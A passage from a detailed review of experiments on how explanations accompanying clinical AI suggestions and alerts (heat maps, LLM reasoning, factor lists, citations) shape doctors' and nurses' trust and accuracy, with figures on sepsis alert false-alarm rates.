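- When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate written explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.
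- When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, text alone did better than the other explanations, because participants tended to agree with text regardless of its quality.
- When accurate explanations came with right suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.

The second result is the best experimental support for the worry that a reasonable-sounding explanation can make a false alarm convincing. It also resembles the earlier ulcer case, in which every listed finding was real but the diagnosis was wrong.

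The last result shows that explanations can help, but a hospital can't show them only when their quality matches that of the advice, because it doesn't know in advance which alerts are wrong. Whether explanations help in practice therefore depends largely on how often wrong alerts come with visibly poor ones. Encouragingly, Kayser and colleagues found that wrong suggestions generally had less accurate explanations. But they picked their 80 images to cover the whole range of explanation quality, so the experiment can't show what mix of good and poor explanations doctors would see in practice.

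The participants liked text best and judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both made equally accurate suggestions. Their preference would have been a poor guide to which display was safer. Kayser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not radiologists. Heat maps may help most when the person reading the image has some training but can't easily find the abnormality alone.

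The strongest result in favour of written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without a language model. The other three groups saw, respectively, GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, and its list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

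Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without the model. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer, though the confidence interval for this difference is wide (0.3 to 14.2 points). Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those who worked without the model.

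The model's answers also differed between the groups. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which is one more correct answer in 20 cases. Since radiologists followed about nine in ten correct answers, that one case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, the benefit of step-by-step reasons remained. When they kept only the cases in which the model's diagnoses and explanations were either all correct or all wrong across formats, the benefit was no longer significant, but this also removed the cases in which the format was most likely to matter.

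Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasons help doctors to spot the model's mistakes. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model allow a check:

| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Answer only | Step-by-step reasons | List of five (first diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
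| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | No such cases | 63.3% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as when they saw only the answer, and far less often with the list of five. These results are based on only a few wrong diagnoses. The reasons seem to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, but not better at catching wrong ones. Radiologists also accepted 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation. This suggests that a wrong explanation rarely leads staff to dismiss a true alert, but also that they don't notice when an explanation is wrong.

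References to the medical literature may be more persuasive still. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians judged that a source cited by the model supported its answer, they adopted correct recommendations 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But they also resisted incorrect ones only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise.

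These differences are very large and go in the same direction for right and wrong advice. However, the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that its source supported it. A citation is also not an account of what drove the answer, since a model may cite a paper that had no influence on it.

### Explanations made wrong on purpose

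Two experiments paired correct advice with wrong explanations, so they come closest to testing faithfulness errors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the one with clinicians. Their software suggests insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists ten factors, or pairs of factors, as its main reasons.

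In the main experiment, four junior and four more senior clinicians set doses for 40 patients, first without help, then with the suggested dose, and then with the suggested dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists had set the reference doses.

| | No help | Suggested dose | Suggested dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
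| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Error was significantly lower with the explanation than with no help, but not significantly lower than with the dose alone. Junior clinicians improved the most. Because everyone saw the explanation last, practice with the same cases could also have contributed to the improvement.

He and colleagues then repeated the procedure with ten cases and faulty explanations. They randomly re-paired the factors with their contributions, so a factor that had raised the suggested dose a little might now appear to have lowered it a lot. Experts checked that none of the faulty explanations matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. The suggested doses still came from the same software, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were faulty.

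When the explanations were wrong, their benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were especially vulnerable. This is direct evidence that a wrong explanation can spoil the effect of useful advice, but it comes from only eight people and ten cases. He and colleagues also measured the benefit with a score that combines dosing accuracy and confidence. Some of the fall may therefore reflect only that clinicians felt less sure when they saw reasons that made no sense, which would be a sensible reaction.

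The faulty explanations were also designed to be implausible, so the experiment did not test explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A clinician might notice that high blood glucose is listed as a reason for less insulin, but has no way to notice that a sensible factor on the list played no part in the calculation.

There is a further difficulty with the explanations that served as the good ones. He and colleagues calculated them by choosing the contributions that made this total as small as possible:

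mismatch with the dosing model's outputs + λ × violations of clinical rules

The first term favours contributions that reproduce what the model does. The second favours contributions that agree with medical knowledge, and a larger λ gives the rules more weight. The rules changed the explanation but not the dosing model.

In an example from He and colleagues, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. This combination should be a reason for more insulin. The original explanation showed it as lowering the suggested dose, but after the clinical rules were added, the explanation showed it as raising the dose.

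He and colleagues treat the original explanation as a mistake, and it may have been one, since such contributions are estimates. But the dosing model may really have responded in the wrong direction, in which case the original explanation was faithful and the correction hid a fault that a doctor needed to know about. Three specialists preferred the final version and judged 74.3% of its items correct in factor, direction and size, compared with 52.5% before. These ratings measure plausibility, so the experiment compared plausible explanations with implausible ones, and it is uncertain how faithful the plausible ones were.

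In the other experiment, *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students of artificial intelligence rather than to clinicians. An imitation of ChatGPT offered an answer and an explanation for each puzzle, and the students then chose from four options and rated their confidence. Its answers were right for 13 puzzles, seven with right explanations and six with misleading ones. The researchers put nine right answers first so that the students would come to trust the system.

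In one puzzle, the students had to find the odd one out. The software gave the right answer, the word "flowers", but supported it with a wrong reason, that the other words were colours. They were all names of flowers.

Students were significantly less accurate when right answers came with misleading explanations than when they came with correct ones. A randomly chosen student's accuracy with correct explanations would be higher than a randomly chosen student's accuracy with misleading ones about 79% of the time. Accuracy fell more among students whose overall accuracy was low. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions, which suggests that the students did not realise they were doing worse.

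Cabitza and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a bad explanation makes people reject good advice. They also say that students seemed satisfied with the explanations and so failed to check the answers. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because the answers were right and a satisfied student who didn't check them would have accepted them. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions, so students may have done worse with misleading explanations because those puzzles were harder. Swapping the explanations between two groups of students would have ruled this out.

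In both experiments, people used good advice less well because of a bad explanation. The hospital equivalent would be a true alert that staff dismiss or act on wrongly. Neither experiment compared faithful and unfaithful explanations of a false alarm. In the puzzle experiment, all six wrong answers had misleading explanations, so there were no wrong answers with faithful explanations to compare them with.

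Researchers could use the earlier gallbladder example to make the missing comparison. All the doctors would see the same alert, but some would see the true reason for it, the order for a blood culture, and others would see a fast pulse and a high white cell count. Both explanations would look sensible. Testing both true and false alerts this way would show how much a plausible but unfaithful explanation changes treatment.

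### Do marks on an X-ray lead to unnecessary scans?

A false alarm can also harm patients by leading to more tests. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, studied how software affected doctors' decisions to order CT scans, which expose patients to radiation and take up time in a crowded emergency department. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and a small one is easy to miss on an X-ray.

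The researchers showed 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye 20 X-rays, ten of them from patients with a pneumothorax. For each X-ray, the doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax. They then saw the software's version of the same image and said whether they would order a CT scan. On the positive images, the software had drawn a coloured box with the label "Pneumothorax" and a confidence score. It left the negative images unmarked.

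In the study by Cırıl and colleagues, the share of responses counted as an intention to order a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The increase was 31.6 percentage points for patients with a pneumothorax and 5.7 points for those without. When the pneumothorax was small, doctors first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of these cases they then chose a CT scan. The software may therefore have helped catch cases that doctors would have missed.

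The experiment does not isolate the effect of the boxes, because they appeared together with the diagnosis and the score, and no group saw the diagnosis alone. The software was also right about every image, because the researchers used only cases in which it agreed with the CT scan. They therefore could not observe what doctors do when a box marks a healthy lung, which could lead to an unnecessary scan. The small increase among patients without a pneumothorax can't have come from boxes, since those images had none.

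Even the overall increase is doubtful. The first question let doctors answer yes, no, or that they were unsure and would order a scan. A doctor who answered "yes" was counted as not wanting a scan, although the question had not asked whether doctors who were sure wanted one. That may explain much of the apparent rise from 2.2% to 30.0% for large, obvious cases. The second question offered no clear way to say that the software had prompted a scan. About 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other. When Cırıl and colleagues left out those pairs, the overall increase fell from 18.6 to 5.1 percentage points, and the increase among patients without a pneumothorax disappeared.

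### Training, time pressure and trust

Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were either error-free or had serious mistakes inserted. About 70% of each group used the suggestions. Physicians who received the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

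*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which aimed to find out whether trained physicians are vulnerable to this bias when using the software is voluntary. They appear to be. The registered plan, *Trust or Verify*, had two groups and graders who didn't know which advice each physician had received. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm. It also didn't vary the explanations separately from the advice.

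In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathologists relied more on a model's suggestions under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. Most of the experiments above had no time limit. Staff on a busy ward have less time to check an explanation, so overreliance could be worse there.

Nurses are often the first to see an alert, but few of these experiments include them. One exception is *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), whose participants were 59 self-identified registered nurses and nine self-identified physicians recruited through an online panel. Each participant accepted or rejected recommendations for 21 invented patients. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were wrong.

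Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the right ones. They made these errors even though they learned after every answer whether the software had been right, which ward staff often can't find out so quickly. As in the dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, what people reported poorly predicted what they did. A nurse may doubt an alert and still act on it. Choudhury and colleagues did not vary the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a better one would have led participants to reject more of the wrong recommendations.

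### The comparisons side by side

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these 53, 38 reported that such displays made the software easier to interpret and improved diagnosis, while 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats added to the workload or caused overreliance. Some studies are in both groups, and the counts give little information about how large the effects were or whether the comparisons were fair. The table gives the most important comparison from each experiment.

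| Experiment | Participants and task | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians, causes of respiratory failure | Biased advice with and without heat maps | 2.3 points more accurate with heat maps, not significant |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians, antidepressants | Wrong advice with four facts and with no explanation | Score of 0.262 compared with 0.298, not significant |
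| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive care doctors, drug and fluid doses | Advice with and without listed factors | No added influence on doses |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* | Clinicians, skin cancer | Advice with and without explanations | Accuracy no better, trust and confidence higher |
| Neurosurgeons in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* | 35 neurosurgeons, medical images | Advice with and without heat maps | 88.5% correct compared with 87.7% |
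| Experiment with boxes and example images | 220 physicians, chest X-rays | Boxes and example images, with no group lacking an explanation | Boxes helped by 7.5 points when advice was right; no clear difference when it was wrong |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students, chest X-rays | Text, heat maps, both and neither | Accurate text made wrong advice more convincing; both together helped by 6.3 points when their quality matched the advice |
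| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists, published cases | Step-by-step reasons and answer only | 7.2 points more accurate with reasons, but the model was also right more often |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | 46 physicians, medical questions | Answers with and without a supporting source, not assigned at random | Physicians adopted more right advice and resisted less wrong advice |
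| He and colleagues, main experiment | 8 clinicians, 40 insulin cases | Suggested dose with and without explanation | Error of 0.89 units compared with 1.01, not significant |
| He and colleagues, faulty explanations | 8 clinicians, 10 insulin cases | Plausible and shuffled explanations | Benefit shrank or reversed with shuffled explanations |
| Cabitza and colleagues | 22 students, logic puzzles | Right answers with correct and misleading explanations | Less accurate with misleading explanations, no significant change in confidence |
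| Cırıl and colleagues | 231 emergency doctors, chest X-rays | Diagnosis with and without marks | Not compared |
| ChatGPT trial described by NEJM Clinician | 44 trained physicians, written cases | Error-free and flawed advice | Worse reasoning with flawed advice; effects of training and explanations not compared |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians, written cases | Advice with and without explanations | Not compared; participants accepted half of the wrong advice |

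## What clinicians look at and what they say

Most of the experiments with written cases and images recorded what clinicians decided, but not whether they had read the explanation. A doctor who rejects bad advice may have noticed a flaw in the explanation, or may never have looked at it. To find out, researchers have tracked clinicians' eye movements and asked them to talk about their decisions.

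### A simulated intensive care ward

Thirty-eight intensive care physicians did a mock ward round in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Two papers describe the experiment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what the physicians decided. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked, as the eye-tracking glasses did not give usable data for the other 19.

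Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they read the notes and the bedside chart, checked the monitor and examined a mannequin, while a researcher played the nurse. They then prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. After that, a large screen showed the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, and the physicians could change their prescriptions. They also said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its doses automatically.

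The researchers had made up the advice. It was safe for four of the patients and unsafe for two, which meant far too much or too little of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Each recommendation came with four explanations:

- a sentence on how much better the system rated these doses than the alternatives;
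- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
- the five inputs that had contributed most;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system in training.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
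| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Eye fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Eye fixations on an explanation | 75 | 94 |

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a second opinion instead of stopping it. A senior colleague would probably have caught such extreme doses, though the experiment did not test this.

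Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which is a form of underreliance. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, and a hospital would not use a system that bad. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would, at the same rates, stop about 42 of those 50 and 276 of the 950 safe ones.

Physicians who stopped a recommendation may still have been influenced by it. Vasopressor doses changed eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice. But the unsafe recommendations were further from what physicians had first prescribed, so even a weak influence could produce a large change. Festor and colleagues therefore also measured each change as a share of the gap between the physician's first dose and the recommended one. By this measure, the influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. The physicians most influenced by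 unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

### Did the explanations help?

Physicians made 37% more fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. The increase for the explanations, from 75 to 94, was smaller and not significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation, which may be too strong a claim. If 75 and 94 are averages for each of the four explanations, as they appear to be, the explanations account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The researchers also calculated afterwards that they had too few physicians to detect a significant difference.

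Physicians also did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after seeing unsafe advice. But they had just assessed the patient and may not have needed to look again to recognise a dangerous dose.

The researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so physicians who ignored the explanations missed nothing that would have helped them tell safe advice from unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the experiment simple, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. Every physician also saw explanations, so we can't tell whether they would have stopped more or fewer unsafe recommendations without them.

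The experiment shows that intensive care physicians usually reject grossly wrong doses when they have examined the patient and have time to think. They were under no time pressure and took 5.4 minutes per case on average. The experiment provides no evidence that they needed explanations to do this, but it can't show whether explanations help with less obvious errors, such as a dose that is somewhat too high or an alert for the wrong disease. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a better design with six groups, in which physicians would see safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

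The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings did not match where they had looked. They gave the past cases only 1.4, although they looked at these more than at any other explanation, after adjusting for each explanation's size on the screen. The past cases contained a lot of text, so they may have taken longer to read. Ratings also did not predict behaviour in the team's earlier dosing experiment.

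### Explanations that send people back to the image

An explanation might be more useful if it told people what to check. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Software gave them advice, which was right for 18 X-rays and wrong for six. Half of the participants could open a card that named an area of the X-ray to inspect and a sign to look for, such as blunting of the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs.

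When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray an average of 8.52 times per image, compared with 6.04 times for those without the card. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.12 seconds compared with 4.26). The card made less difference when the advice was right. This may be a counterexample to the Imperial experiment, because participants who had an explanation checked bad advice more closely.

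The extra checking may not have improved decisions much. Participants with the card correctly rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, while those without it rejected 51.2%. The difference was about nine decisions out of 168 in each group, and Han and colleagues do not present it as evidence of better diagnosis.

The group with the card also had more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28 in the group without it), and students may look back and forth more with or without the card. Each X-ray also came with the same advice for every participant. The six with wrong advice may have been harder to read, which could explain why the card made more difference for them.

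The card was more like a reminder of how to look for fluid than a report of what had driven the advice. The researchers had written the advice themselves, so there was no model to explain. A reminder can't be unfaithful, because it doesn't describe a model. It could still help after a false alarm by showing the clinician what they should be able to find if the alert is right.

Some clinicians have asked for explanations they can check. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that developed software to estimate the risk of cerebral palsy from videos. Clinicians wanted to see the parts of the video that had raised the risk score, so they could watch them again and decide whether they agreed. The developers had assumed they would want technical details of how the model worked. One clinician said she would be accountable for the final decision. Unlike the card, these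 clips would be an explanation of the score, so they could mislead clinicians if the software chose clips that had not influenced it.

A clinician who looks more closely at an image isn't always checking it because of an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. The dermatologists made more fixations when the case was complex and when they disagreed with the software, whether or not it gave an explanation.

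The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9% with the software's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with both the diagnosis and explanations. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. But they had already diagnosed the same images without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Correct alerts with conflicting explanations

Eye tracking shows where clinicians look but not how they interpret an explanation. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them two patients whose deterioration a model had correctly predicted. One patient was the case described earlier, in which only one of the two explanation methods listed the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

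Such disagreements are common in computer tests, but they did not worry most of the participants. Several gave reasons for this:

- They would examine the patient anyway. A senior nurse said that even if the explanation was poor, "it's up to us to…rule out what's going on with the patient".
- Different findings can lead to the same decision. A senior doctor could think of many cases in which different pieces of evidence had supported one conclusion.
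- False alarms seemed a bigger problem. Participants said that too many would lead to alarm fatigue and make staff stop trusting the system.

Six of the 14 said in some form that they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This makes sense if an alert is only a request to see the patient. The nurse can find out what is wrong once a correct alert has brought them to someone who needs help, but a false alert wastes a visit even if its explanation is good.

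But the explanation may also affect what staff look for when they arrive. In the earlier heart failure example, the alert was correct, but an explanation that put low blood pressure first led the doctor to give fluid. The participants expected to assess their patients independently, but the interviews could not test whether they would.

Scenarios with only correct alerts also cannot show how staff would treat false ones. Rahman and colleagues chose correct alerts deliberately, partly to check that staff would not dismiss a good prediction because of a poor explanation. The participants' answers are reassuring on that point. On a ward, though, nobody knows at first whether an alert is correct, so a nurse cannot follow advice to trust the accurate ones. If the alert is false, the explanation could mislead staff as it did in the earlier ulcer case.

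Two conflicting explanations might be a useful warning that at least one of them is incomplete or wrong. Staff who expect explanations to disagree could miss that warning. The participants were describing what they thought they would do. They saw a prototype on a screen, and the decision support they had used before was not AI-driven.

### Fit with what clinicians already believe

Twelve of the 14 participants linked their trust to how well the software agreed with their own thinking, although conflicting explanations didn't worry them. One senior doctor preferred the second method's list because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

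In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed how prior beliefs affect treatment decisions. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing fluid and vasopressor doses for four sepsis patients based on real records. For one patient, the clinicians had no advice. For the others, they saw a recommendation from the AI Clinician system, either alone, with the five inputs that contributed most to it, or with a chart of what other clinicians had done in similar cases. The researchers picked patients for whom the system disagreed with usual practice.

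Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the list of inputs, and said it increased their confidence more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with or without the list, compared with 33% for clinicians who saw no advice.

The recordings help explain why the average hardly moved. Seven clinicians never changed a decision because of the advice, usually because they had already made up their minds. Twelve adapted it, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by giving the fluid first and waiting. Three either followed each recommendation completely or ignored it, and two accepted some part of every recommendation.

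Explanations changed some decisions, both toward the advice and against it. One clinician wanted to restart a vasopressor but gave fluid instead after seeing how few others would have restarted it. Another went against the advice because they couldn't see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, would justify giving fluid. Opposite effects like these could have cancelled out in the earlier dosing experiment, though these cases don't show how often they occur.

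We can't say whether these changes were improvements, because experts disagree about the right doses. With alerts, the same habit could lead clinicians to believe a false alarm or dismiss a true one, depending on how familiar the listed reasons look.

### Information about the system itself

Hospitals can also tell staff how a system was developed and how accurate it is. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information affects physicians' confidence. It surveyed 420 US primary care physicians between May 2023 and January 2024. The survey presented a story and randomly selected the next part at three points, a design called a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART).

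The physicians read about a 33-year-old woman and a fictional tool called MedAssist. Some had to decide whether to refer her for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and others whether to prescribe an antidepressant. Each physician read either a five-sentence or a ten-sentence description of the tool. The longer description added where developers had trained it, what data they had used and a measure of its accuracy.

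The extra information had no significant effect on how confident physicians felt or on whether they thought the tool had improved their care. But physicians who had used AI or knew it well gave higher ratings on five-point scales, by 0.27 points for how much the tool had improved their confidence and 0.35 points for how much it had improved their care. They did not rate the tool as more trustworthy. Physicians who already liked AI may have been more likely to try it, so we can't conclude that experience caused the higher ratings.

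The survey is only indirect evidence about explanations of alerts. The extra sentences described the tool in general and gave no reasons for its advice about the patient in the case. The case also had no right answer, so the survey can't show whether the information would help physicians reject bad advice. Only 19% of the physicians had used AI in clinical practice when they answered, and the share is probably much higher now.

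The type of decision may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, physicians relied slightly more on their own examination when deciding whether to prescribe a drug than whether to refer the patient. Staff might therefore question an explanation more closely before giving a treatment than before ordering a test, but this survey did not check whether they do.

### Experience and time pressure

Several of the clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues thought that junior staff would benefit most from explanations, because they are still learning. Junior staff may also be the least able to notice when an explanation is wrong. The evidence on experience is mixed:

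| Study | Task | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Sepsis doses, 38 physicians | No significant difference in how often junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe advice |
| *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* | Ear infections, students and primary care physicians | Wrong advice misled students most, and its effect fell with experience |
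| *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* | Need for hospital admission, 10 clinicians | More experienced clinicians agreed with the software more |

In the admission study, clinicians agreed with the software 86% of the time on average, even though some of its predictions were wrong. The study had only ten participants, so the link with experience could be a coincidence. The wrong predictions also seemed to involve borderline patients, for whom experience may help less. A hospital still shouldn't assume that its senior staff will catch a misleading explanation.

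In the Imperial experiment, junior physicians were more likely to ask for another opinion (70% compared with 28% of senior physicians). Counting these requests, junior physicians stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and senior physicians 91%. Access to a colleague protected patients from the less experienced doctors' mistakes, but a colleague may not be free at night or on a busy shift.

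Time pressure could make overreliance worse, but there is little evidence from clinicians. The experiment with pathologists described earlier found more reliance under time pressure. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a non-clinical experiment, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They followed an automated system most when they had the least time, which mostly helped them because the system was usually right. They were not significantly more likely to accept its errors under pressure, but it made too few errors to settle the question.

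Some explanations take longer to check against the patient than others. A second look at an X-ray takes a few seconds, but to confirm a breathing rate, a nurse has to walk to the bedside and count breaths. Staff are more likely to skip the slower check, even if it is the only one that would expose a false alarm.

### Explanations as arguments within a team

Most experiments test one clinician at a time, but in hospitals an alert often passes through several people. One junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that these tools become "kind of bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. *The AI Colleague*, a viewpoint article on medical education, warns that a phrase such as "the algorithm says" can shift authority within a team. If the alert included an explanation, the person citing the algorithm could cite that as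 well.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases in the Imperial experiment, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the advice. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it, and the others did not change their decisions. A real colleague might be more persuasive than a researcher with a script, especially if they could point to a list of reasons on the screen.

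Staff may also supply an explanation when the software gives none. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians who used Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital. When the software rated a patient as high risk, a nurse elsewhere in the hospital read the patient's records and phoned the physician. Physicians sometimes asked why the patient was high risk, but the software didn't show why. One nurse said, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way".

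Nurses often opened these calls with findings from the records, such as a cough or a lactate test, to show that they had reviewed the case. A physician could easily mistake these findings for the factors behind the software's score. The nurse's review is valuable as a second opinion, but it has the same weakness as an explanation of the score as text from a language model that sees only the patient's data and the score.

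One physician thought instead that ordering blood cultures triggered the alerts. They said that whenever they ordered cultures, a call about the same patient followed within about an hour. If they were right, Sepsis Watch's alerts partly reflected the physician's own suspicion, as in the earlier gallbladder example. A nurse who mentioned only the cough and the lactate would then have made the alert sound more independent of that suspicion than it was.

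Rank affects these conversations too. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that they would not argue with a physician who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient and the nurse had not. Another thought that physicians who didn't know them would be hard to press for antibiotics. A list of reasons could help such a nurse speak up about a patient whose illness the physician had underestimated, but it could equally help the nurse win an argument about a false alarm that the physician had rightly dismissed.

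Details can also get lost when a nurse relays an alert to a doctor. With COMPOSER, the doctor may hear only the nurse's summary of the inputs listed on the screen. Boussina and colleagues found that patients were more likely to receive timely antibiotics when nurses passed the alert on, though nurses may have passed on the more worrying cases. The researchers did not record what the nurses told the doctors, so nobody knows how often nurses described inputs that contributed to the score as signs that the patient had sepsis.

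## Evidence from alerts in use in hospitals

Most sepsis alerts in daily use are false, so there are many false alarms that a misleading explanation could make convincing. It is much harder to establish how often staff respond to these alarms by treating patients who don't need it, and how much the explanation contributes.

### How often the alerts are wrong

Epic makes the patient records software that many US hospitals use, and supplies sepsis models with it. In October 2026, JAMA Pediatrics published an evaluation of Epic's model for children that covered 166,943 emergency visits at eight facilities in New York. According to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, the model detected 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct.

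When 3% of alerts are correct, staff receive about 33 alerts for each correct one. The model detected about 68 cases of sepsis and missed about 121, and the figures imply roughly 2,200 false alerts. Those false alerts occurred in only about 1.3% of the visits without sepsis, but the share of correct alerts is low mainly because just one visit in about 900 involved sepsis. For half of its alerts to be correct, the model would have to catch the same cases while raising false alerts in only 0.04% of the visits without sepsis.

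TechTarget also reports, as a strength, that 99% of the children who triggered no alert did not have sepsis. But about 99.9% of all the children did not have sepsis, so staff learned very little from the absence of an alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had defined sepsis by the Phoenix criteria, while hospitals may use another definition, and that each hospital checks and adjusts the model for its own patients. A broader definition would make more of the alerts correct, but more than a thousand of the falsely flagged children would have to count as septic for half of the alerts to be correct.

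Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated Epic's newest adult sepsis model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. At a threshold where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

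The new model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score separately and looked only for sepsis in the next 12 hours, they found 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts on the same patient for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

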